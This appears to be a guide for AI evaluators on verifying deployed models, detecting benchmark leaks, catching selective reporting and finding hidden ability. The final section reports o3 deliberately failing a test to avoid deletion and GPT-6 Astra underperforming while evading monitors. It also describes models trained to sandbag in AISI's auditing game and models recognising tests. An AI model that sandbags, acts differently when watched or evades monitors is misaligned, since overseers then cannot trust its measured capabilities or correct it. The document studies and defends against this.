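The most certain check is to compare cryptographic hashes of the tested model's files and the deployed model's files, which requires access to the files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

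An evaluator can compute a hash of the weights on the machine that runs the test, and an inspector can later compute it again on the machines that serve the public. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

If the hashes differ, the inspector does not know how much the models differ, because even saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. A hash that the developer computes and sends by email proves nothing about which files are on its servers. Since the weights are only part of the product, the evaluator should also record hashes of the system instructions, filters, settings and software that runs the model.

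A hash identifies a model but does not show which model produced a particular score, so the evaluator also needs a record of each test run, containing the hashes, the version of the test, the start time and a hash of the model's outputs. Whoever makes the record signs it digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. If only the developer signs, the developer can't later deny having made the record, but it may still be false, so it is better for the evaluator to compute the hashes and sign as well. Each record can also include the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can remove a run from the middle of the series without detection. This doesn't help if the developer never recorded the run.

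### Let the hardware confirm what ran

Secure hardware can confirm which model ran without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects the program and data inside it from the machine's owner. In a process called attestation, the chip measures what it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key from the manufacturer. A user can then check the signed measurement against the hash in the evaluation report.

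*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much secure mode slows one Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, the chip produced 943 tokens a second in secure mode and 971 otherwise, a loss of about 3%. The delay before the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. These slowdowns look tolerable, but a frontier model runs across many chips, so its slowdown could be quite different.

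Attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer. It also requires the developer's cooperation, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software whose measurement they are checking. A developer could still run the approved model on one attested machine and send most customers to other machines, so users need a way to request attestation for their own sessions.

In principle, a mathematical proof could replace trust in the manufacturer. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one such system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a public service.

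### Compare the answers

An evaluator who can only send prompts through an interface has to compare answers statistically. In a two-sample test, the evaluator collects answers from a reference model and from the interface, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), is an early study of this method. It measures the difference with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

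MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference model to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the interface, and E means the average over such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

For example, suppose two 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average when both come from the same model, but at only 9 when one comes from each model. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models it would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the result, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 8 of the random splits give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the evaluator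 can conclude that the models differ.

With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for compression and watermarking (hidden marks in the text). Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the answers from 11 differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the audit, and its services passed every test. The team disclosed this in the paper and made the code public, so others can repeat the work.

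Later research found the method easier to defeat than these figures suggest. Cai and colleagues found that it detected compressed copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance if a company sent only 20% of requests to the compressed copy. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because system instructions can make it give a false one. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore proposes a test whose prompts resemble ordinary traffic.

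Newer methods are much more sensitive. Some interfaces report the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and compared these probabilities over time. In trials on open models with small modifications, their method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao's test and 50% for guessing. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace supplied the necessary probabilities.

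Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect model changes without needing token probabilities. They find prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so a model that used to alternate between two answers starts to give only one. The method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. The researchers watched 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One company's public change log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

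More queries per prompt make false alarms much less likely. When two tokens are exactly tied, three queries to an unchanged model will all return the same token a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25), which looks like a change. With ten queries, this happens 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002). The researchers used three queries on each of five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

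*KBF* (2026) reports even better results for detecting resellers that substitute another model. Its method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. But 16 checks are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the true false alarm rate were 17%, 16 checks would still produce none about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Some resellers appear to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Of the 24 model services they tested, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own interface but around 37% through the unofficial ones. They caution that a failed check supports the suspicion of substitution but does not prove it or show intent.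 An evaluator should never buy access from such a service, because the results may come from a different model.

Most of this research concerns open models, whose original weights anyone can obtain as a reference. Outsiders have no such reference for a closed frontier model, so the evaluator should save a large set of answers while it still has access to the tested version, using the same instructions and filters that the public will get. After release, it can send the same prompts from ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot identify as the evaluator's, then compare the new answers with the saved ones.

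### How many prompts are enough

A very sensitive test may detect a harmless change, so the evaluator also needs to compare the behaviour that matters. Suppose the tested version refused 95% of dangerous requests, and the evaluator wants to know whether the public version refuses only 90%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

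The two refusal rates are p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.90, and their average is p̄ = 0.925. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the evaluator needs about 435 prompts for each version and would still miss a real drop of this size one time in five. The prompts should all be different, because repeating the same 20 shows only how the models handle those 20.

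Rare behaviour needs far more prompts because the difference between the rates is so small. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious misbehaviour flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol attempted the same number of tasks, the rates were about 0.06% and 0.13%. By the same formula, an evaluator would need roughly 30,000 tasks per model to tell the two apart. With 435 tasks each, the evaluator should expect less than one flag from either model and would learn almost nothing.

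A variant with a hidden trigger, which misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, is even harder to detect because random prompts may never include that phrase. Comparing answers can give good evidence that two models differ, but it can't prove that they are the same. When testing for the most dangerous capabilities, evaluators should insist on hashes or attestation.

### When the tested model should be different

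Evaluators sometimes have good reason to test a version of a model that the public can't use. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block requests related to hacking) turned off. The result is still useful for assessing the public version, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

"Safeguards off" is too vague for a report because developers use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI describes refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later monitoring for misuse. Turning off the classifiers leaves the learned refusals in place, so the model may still refuse part of the task and look less capable than it is.

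AISI gave a good example of disclosure when it described an incident in July 2026 that involved other models. It said that the developers' cyber classifiers were off, that the agent had access to the open internet, why it had chosen these conditions, and that the public does not get models in this form. A complete report should state:

- which safeguards were off and which remained on;
- whether the weights were the same as in the released model, with the hash;
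- any differences in instructions, tools and token budget;
- the result of the same test with the public safeguards on, or a statement that nobody ran it;
- which claims about the public product the result does not support.

The developer has to state these conditions when it cites the result. If it quotes a low score without saying that the evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint, readers will assume the score applies to the product they are using.

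### When an old result lapses

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A lapsed result is still true of the old version, but the developer should stop citing it as evidence about the new one. Which changes matter depends on the finding:

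| Change after the test | "The model could not do this" | "The safeguards prevented this" |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Lapses | Lapses |
| New instructions or tools, or a larger token budget | Lapses if the change could help the model | Lapses |
| New filters, same weights | Stands if the filters were off in the test | Lapses |
| Compressed copy of the same model | Repeat part of the test | Repeat part of the test |
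| New servers | Stands if a comparison of answers finds no difference | Stands if a comparison of answers finds no difference |

A finding that a model *can* do something dangerous should still apply after an update until the developer shows that the ability is gone. To show this, the developer should have to let an evaluator repeat the test with at least as much effort as before.

A developer should at least repeat the 435-prompt comparison after a small update, even one made for an unrelated purpose. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles also changed enough for their test to detect after only 42 training steps. This result doesn't show that the change was harmful, but it does mean that a developer can't assume a coding update leaves refusals unchanged.

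A stronger objection is that developers often need to update quickly for safety reasons, such as to block a newly discovered way around the filters. If every update required a full evaluation first, users would stay exposed for longer. Developers should be able to release such a fix immediately, mark the old result as lapsed, and have the evaluator repeat the relevant tests within a fixed period, such as 30 days. But if an update adds new abilities, the developer should wait for the new result before releasing it.

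Results also need an expiry date, because a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Attackers find new ways past its filters, and other companies build better tools for running the model. Six months would be a reasonable limit for a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, though nobody has good evidence for an exact figure.

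## Check for leaked questions and selected results

A score can mislead even when it comes from the right model. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or someone may have run the test in many ways and reported only the result that suited them.

### How test questions leak

Test material can get into training data by accident. Some of the web pages that developers use for training quote test questions, public collections of training exercises sometimes include them, and developers have models write new exercises based on old test problems. A developer can also add test questions on purpose, and the resulting score looks the same to an outsider.

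Leaked questions can raise scores substantially. In one experiment, they added an average of 8.82 points across six benchmarks (Wang, Li and colleagues, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025). But *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the same number of leaked copies has less effect when training is longer, so a few copies may have little effect on a frontier model's scores.

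### Look for traces of the test

The most direct check is to search the training data for benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes a search for any run of eight tokens that also appears in a question from one of 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents had matches.

An evaluator can't reliably find leaked questions by reading a sample of the documents. If 0.026% of documents contain a leaked question, a random sample of 1,000 has a 77% chance of including none of those documents (0.99974¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77). The contract should therefore let the evaluator run its own search over the complete data.

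Exact matching misses questions that someone has reworded or translated. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that reworded duplicates are widespread in training data and that standard cleaning methods remove few of them. Approximate searches catch more. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 suspected leaks that only its approximate search flagged. Looser matching produces more false alarms, though, and no search can find documents that the developer left out of the copy of the training data it supplied.

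Test makers can put a canary string, which is a long random string, in every file of a test to make leaks easier to trace. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string from their training data, and an evaluator can ask the model to complete the string from its first few characters. If the model succeeds, it has almost certainly trained on something that contained the string. It may have seen the questions even if it fails, because people often copy questions without the string, and a dishonest developer can delete it.

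Another test uses the order of the questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, start from the fact that the order of questions in a test file is usually arbitrary. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. The evaluator obtains the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions and repeats this many times. The p-value is:

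p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

Here m is the number of shuffles, and k is the number of shuffled versions to which the model assigns a higher probability than to the published one. If the published order has a higher probability than all 99 shuffled versions, p is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. A model that had not seen the file would produce this result 1% of the time.

Oren and colleagues also developed a more sensitive version, which cuts the file into pieces and compares the published order with the average shuffle in each piece. They planted ten test sets in the data they used to train a small model. Their method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once.

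The advantage of this test is that its false-alarm rate is known, provided that the questions are in an arbitrary order. The test flagged fourteen parts of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, in models that should not have seen them, probably because the questions followed some natural order. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged all but one of the open models it examined, but some of these results may also be false alarms caused by question order. The test also requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't supply, and it misses questions that someone reworded or reordered before training.

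Tests like these have become less reliable as training methods have changed. Wang and colleagues found that ten detection methods weakened or failed on reasoning models. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods did little better than guessing when the leak happened during reinforcement learning, although the method it proposes did better. A negative result from any of these tests does not prove that the questions stayed secret.

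### Ask new questions of the same difficulty

A better approach is to write new questions and see whether the model's score falls. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. People wrote the 1,205 problems in its new set, GSM1k, without help from AI.

A fall in the score means little if the new problems are harder, so the researchers checked the match in three ways:

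- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.
- Other people solved 4.36 new problems on average in 15 minutes, and 4.07 old ones.
- Two models that had not trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 showed little or no difference. This doesn't prove that the leading models had never seen GSM8k, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models may have seen it but learned to solve such problems anyway. Whether they had seen it matters little to someone who only wants to know if the score reflects real ability.

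Small sets of new questions can miss a leak. If a model scores around 80%, its scores on GSM8k's 1,319 test problems and GSM1k's 1,205 have to differ by more than about 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With only 100 new problems, they would have to differ by more than about 8 points, so even the worst cases in this study might have gone undetected.

Testing can also expose new questions, because an evaluator who uses the developer's interface sends every question to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers would train on these questions, but still held some back in case they did.

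### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software. Its 500 problems come from 12 public projects, and a model passes a problem if its repair passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision.

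OpenAI first examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct repairs, for example because a repair did not use a function name that the problem never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for features that the problem did not ask for.
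- 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems it represents are 16% of all 500. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The record was already 80.9%, so any further rise would soon have been better evidence of leakage than of skill.

OpenAI had already noticed signs of leakage in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording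 of the task for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem from its ID number alone.

The transcripts OpenAI published are convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the problems. But OpenAI did not report how many problems each model recognised or how much this raised its score, so nobody can use the audit to correct old scores.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks. Five months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too. Broken tasks lower a model's score and leaked questions raise it, so the total can look plausible even when a benchmark has many of both. Broken tasks are more dangerous when the score informs a safety decision, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

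### When the developer wants a low score

Leaked answers make a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous capability. An accidental leak could cause a false alarm and an unnecessary delay. But a developer that wants permission to release its model has no reason to leak the answers on purpose, and would gain more from training the model to fail the test.

Secrecy still matters because a developer that knows the questions can train the model to fail those specific questions. New questions of matched difficulty can expose this too, because the model does better on them than on the old ones, the opposite of what happens when a model has memorised answers. If a model solves 20% of a known set of hacking problems and 45% of an equally difficult new set, the evaluator should investigate even though neither score looks inflated. Training the model to fail at hacking in general would lower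 both scores, so this comparison would not detect it.

Leaks are also a serious problem for tests of safeguards. A developer that has seen the evaluator's 435 dangerous requests can train the model to refuse exactly those, and the refusal rate will then be a poor measure of how the model responds to requests that are worded differently.

### Choosing among runs

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the model has an even chance of solving each one, independently of the others. Its true success rate is 50%. The standard error of one run's score, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is:

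√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

If someone runs the test 20 times, the lowest and highest scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below and above the true rate, or about 41% and 59%. The developer could report 41% to a regulator and 59% to customers, and both would be genuine scores from the same model on the same test.

The usual 95% confidence interval around 41% would be roughly 31% to 51%. This interval would not look suspicious, because the formula assumes that nobody chose the run. The average of all 20 runs would have a standard error of only 1.1 points.

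Scores on real tests may vary less between runs. If a model always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the others, all 20 runs will score 50%. Evaluators should therefore publish how much the score varied between runs, so readers can see how much anyone could have gained by choosing which run to report.

Other choices can move the score even without luck:

- **Tasks.** If the developer looks at the 41% run and discards ten tasks that the model solved, claiming they were faulty, the score becomes 31 out of 90, or 34%. Since many benchmarks really do contain faulty tasks, reviewers should decide which to exclude before they know which ones the model solved.
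- **Scoring rules.** A model that solves each task half the time will solve 87.5% of them at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). A report that gives only "the success rate" could mean either figure.
- **Variants.** A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best or the worst.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-documented case of companies choosing among variants comes from LMArena, the website where Meta entered its customised version of Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about 2 million user comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 organisations. It found that some companies could test many private variants at once without having to publish the scores. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including variants in LMArena's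 separate ranking for models that handle images.

The researchers tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

It is unclear how much Meta could have gained. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only 10 variants. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

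In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It calculated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new users voted. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, and said that any company could test as many variants as LMArena's system had room for.

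A rough calculation gives a result between the two sides' positions. The intervals for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and had each received about as many votes as those copies, the highest-scoring one would have scored roughly 20 points too high by luck, though more votes would reduce that error.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena is right that choosing the best variant does not in itself distort the results, provided the company releases that variant, and that new votes gradually correct a lucky score. But a safety evaluation usually ends when the evaluator delivers the report, so nothing corrects a lucky result afterwards.

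Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to ban companies from withdrawing scores and to limit them to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena's September 2025 policy has neither rule, but it treats the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This corrects for lucky early scores, but readers still can't tell how many variants the company tried.

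### One model, two harnesses

The harness can matter more than anything else on this list. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, got the lower score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize also published results for six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and the 12 scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

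Nobody manipulated the results here, because ARC Prize published every combination with its cost and explained what each harness measures. OpenAI had argued for the second kind of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Turning on the two settings raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that its products use these settings, so a test without them underestimates what customers get. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies. Both arguments are sound, so reports should give both scores.

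The scores were quoted without their harness labels almost immediately. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in its opening paragraphs. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, would have been 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

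Attackers will use whichever harness works best, so a safety decision based on a test of dangerous capability should depend on the highest score a competent evaluator can obtain, even if the developer defends a weaker harness as neutral and simple. Scores from a standard harness are still useful for tracking trends.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Dishonest choice it exposes | Main cost |
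|---|---|---|
| A plan registered before testing | Changing the tasks, scoring rule, harness or number of runs after seeing results | Several days of preparation and less freedom during the test |
| Questions held by the evaluator | Training the model on the questions, or rehearsing the test in private | Writing and checking new questions again and again |
| A tamper-evident log of every run | Reporting only the convenient runs or variants | Control over how runs start, and checks for unrecorded ones |
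| Raw transcripts | Miscounting successes, or discarding good runs as faulty | Reading time and protection of secrets |
| Re-running a random sample | Inventing or altering results, or misstating the settings | Computing power and continued access to the model |

A registered plan should identify the model by its hash and list the tasks, the harness, the token budget, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the permitted reasons for excluding a task or a run. It should also name the main score. The evaluator gives a dated copy to someone outside both organisations, and anyone can later compare it with the report.

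The plan can let evaluators change methods during testing if the report separates planned results from exploratory ones. This addresses the usual objection that testing for dangerous abilities requires improvisation. An evaluator who discovers on the third day that a different tool doubles the model's success rate should use it. An unplanned success still shows that the model has the ability, so exploration is mainly a problem when someone uses it to explain away a high score.

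A plan is also worth little if the developer has already run the test 20 times in private and proposes the settings that gave the lowest score. Questions that only the evaluator holds prevent this, but they are expensive to write. Zhang and colleagues had people write 2,108 arithmetic problems for GSM1k and kept 1,205, and problems about hacking or biology need experts who are much harder to find. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator can let an independent reviewer inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish them once it stops using them, as Zhang and colleagues promised to do with GSM1k.

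Even chained, signed records can't reveal a run that nobody recorded, so it is safest to start every run from the evaluator's own machine, which records it automatically. If the developer runs the test itself, the evaluator can compare the log with records of computing use. If the log lists 3 runs but the developer's servers did enough work for 20, the developer has to explain the difference. The log should also include interrupted runs and abandoned variants, with a reason for each.

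A reviewer can use transcripts to check whether the model really solved the tasks marked as solved, and whether a run the developer discarded as a "server fault" failed for that reason. Reading them is also the only way to find runs where the model cheated. Publishing the transcripts in full would leak the questions, so the reviewer usually has to read them privately.

Re-running an evaluation is the best protection against invented figures, but it can't prove that a developer selected which results to report. Suppose the developer reports its 41% run, and a back-checker runs the same 100 tasks four times and averages 50%. The standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points (√(5² + 2.5²)), so chance alone would produce a gap of at least 9 points in either direction about 11% of the time. The back-checker has a better estimate of the model's ability, but would need the log to prove that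 anyone hid 19 runs.

The cost of re-running a test varies widely from test to test. ARC Prize's run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, so 20 such runs would cost more than $500,000, while repeating a random tenth of the games would cost around $2,600. An evaluator with a small budget should first check the registered plan and the log, which requires little more than staff time, and then spend the remaining money on new questions that test the capability most important to the decision.

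## Check whether the model performs differently under test

An evaluator can test the right model with fresh questions, count every run and still get a misleading result, because a model may perform differently in a test than in use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do this, but a language model can start doing it without anyone intending it.

### Four causes of a falsely safe result

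| Cause | Example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The evaluator gives the model poor tools or too few tokens | Better tools or a larger budget raise the score |
| Training to underperform | Training has suppressed the model's hacking ability | A little further training brings back much more ability than it adds to similar models |
| Recognition of the test | The model refuses a harmful request because it has noticed signs of a test | Its behaviour changes when someone removes those signs and keeps the task the same |
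| Cheating | The model hunts for the answer instead of solving the task, and the evaluator counts this as a failure | Transcripts show forbidden actions, and the score depends on how the evaluator counts them |

A model that recognises a test can also do badly on purpose. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note warning that high scores would lead to deletion. It worked out the right answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

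A released model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous whether testing missed that ability through carelessness or deception. But the cause matters a great deal for the developer's liability. The developer made a mistake if it tried hard to bring out the ability and missed it, but it deceived its readers if it trained the model to fail and published the low score.

Tests of the model can rarely show whether a developer made it underperform deliberately or by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer can cause underperformance accidentally, for example in a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Proving intent therefore requires training records, earlier internal scores and staff messages. An evaluator who finds hidden ability should report it immediately, even if no one yet knows why it was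 hidden.

### Look for hidden ability

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in an ordinary test and the best score that experts can get from it. If a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks in a standard run and 45 when specialists give it better tools and prompts, the gap is 25 points. The gap alone doesn't show its cause, so the specialists can repeat the comparison on a similar model that they trust. If they add 22 points to that model's score, the standard test was probably just weak, but if they add only 3, the tested model needs further investigation.

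Briefly training the model further on a few worked examples is a stronger check. So few examples can't teach a model to hack, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the skill.

Adding noise to a model, by making small random changes to its weights, usually makes it perform worse. If the model improves instead, the noise may have disrupted whatever was holding it back. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that in 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, a single random change raised a sandbagging model's score by more than any change had raised the normal model's.

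Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. They train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to distinguish activations that accompany honest statements from those that accompany dishonest ones, then use it to check which kind the model produces during the test.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a further check that clinical psychologists use on people suspected of faking an impairment. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. Guessing produces 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tries, so a person who scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. The check failed on small language models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to do badly, mostly favoured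 the same answer position. A score well below chance is therefore good evidence of sandbagging, but a score near chance does not rule it out.

### AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tried most of these methods in a contest between two teams at AISI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. Some models also had harmless oddities, which tested whether the blue team would raise false alarms.

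| Round | Time allowed | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with simpler models | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, without training the models | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, with training allowed | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first part of the final and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first part, the blue team was confident that only one of the five was fit for release, and that model was a sandbagger.

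The false alarms are as worrying as the misses. The blue team gave a 95% chance of sandbagging to an honest model that was a copy of the small reference model, padded to look larger. An AI tool that analysed transcripts flagged another honest model partly because the model's score of 49.9% was so close to half. The rules may have made this worse, since the blue team could win only by being very confident about the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its confidence.

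Prompting misled the blue team most. The team tried many instructions, including Bible verses, and found that seemingly irrelevant ones could raise the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging models.

Further training worked best. The blue team trained four of the five models, using a single correct solution to a task each time, and then repeated the test. This fully restored one sandbagger's ability. The team ran out of time to try it on the other sandbagger's weak task, hacking, but the researchers later confirmed that it worked there too. But the same training raised some honest models' scores by about 10 points. It also overstated what the second sandbagger was hiding: that model gained about 35 points, although the red team knew it was hiding only 13. Training that model on other kinds of task revealed nothing.

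Noise was much less useful than in the 2024 experiments. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best score under noise by its normal score. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. A model that normally scores 40% would therefore rise to about 44% if it were sandbagging and 42% if it were not. That difference is far too small to support an accusation.

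Probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, but harmless habits in other models also triggered them, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), reports that probes perform differently from model to model and generalise poorly to new kinds of deception.

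UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect in practice. A safety decision should therefore use the model's score after further training, even if nobody knows why it rose. If the training taught the model something new, the evaluator will overestimate the danger, which is the safer error. For the same reason, the higher score should not be treated as proof that the developer hid something. Outside evaluators often lack permission to train the model, so their contract should grant it. The method also needs correct solutions for the model to copy, which are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research.

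The game involved only ten models and one blue team, so its detection rates are rough. It was also close to a worst case, because the red team could directly train models to underperform, as a dishonest developer could. A model that decides on its own to underperform may have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could catch it. UK AISI searched its past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none. But evaluators can't count on written reasoning for much longer. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform in evaluations without being detected.

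### How often models recognise a test

Frontier models are good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

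These scores depend on the method. A badly chosen set of questions lowered a model's score by up to 0.08. Models also rated transcripts written by Claude as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of transcripts could change the ranking.

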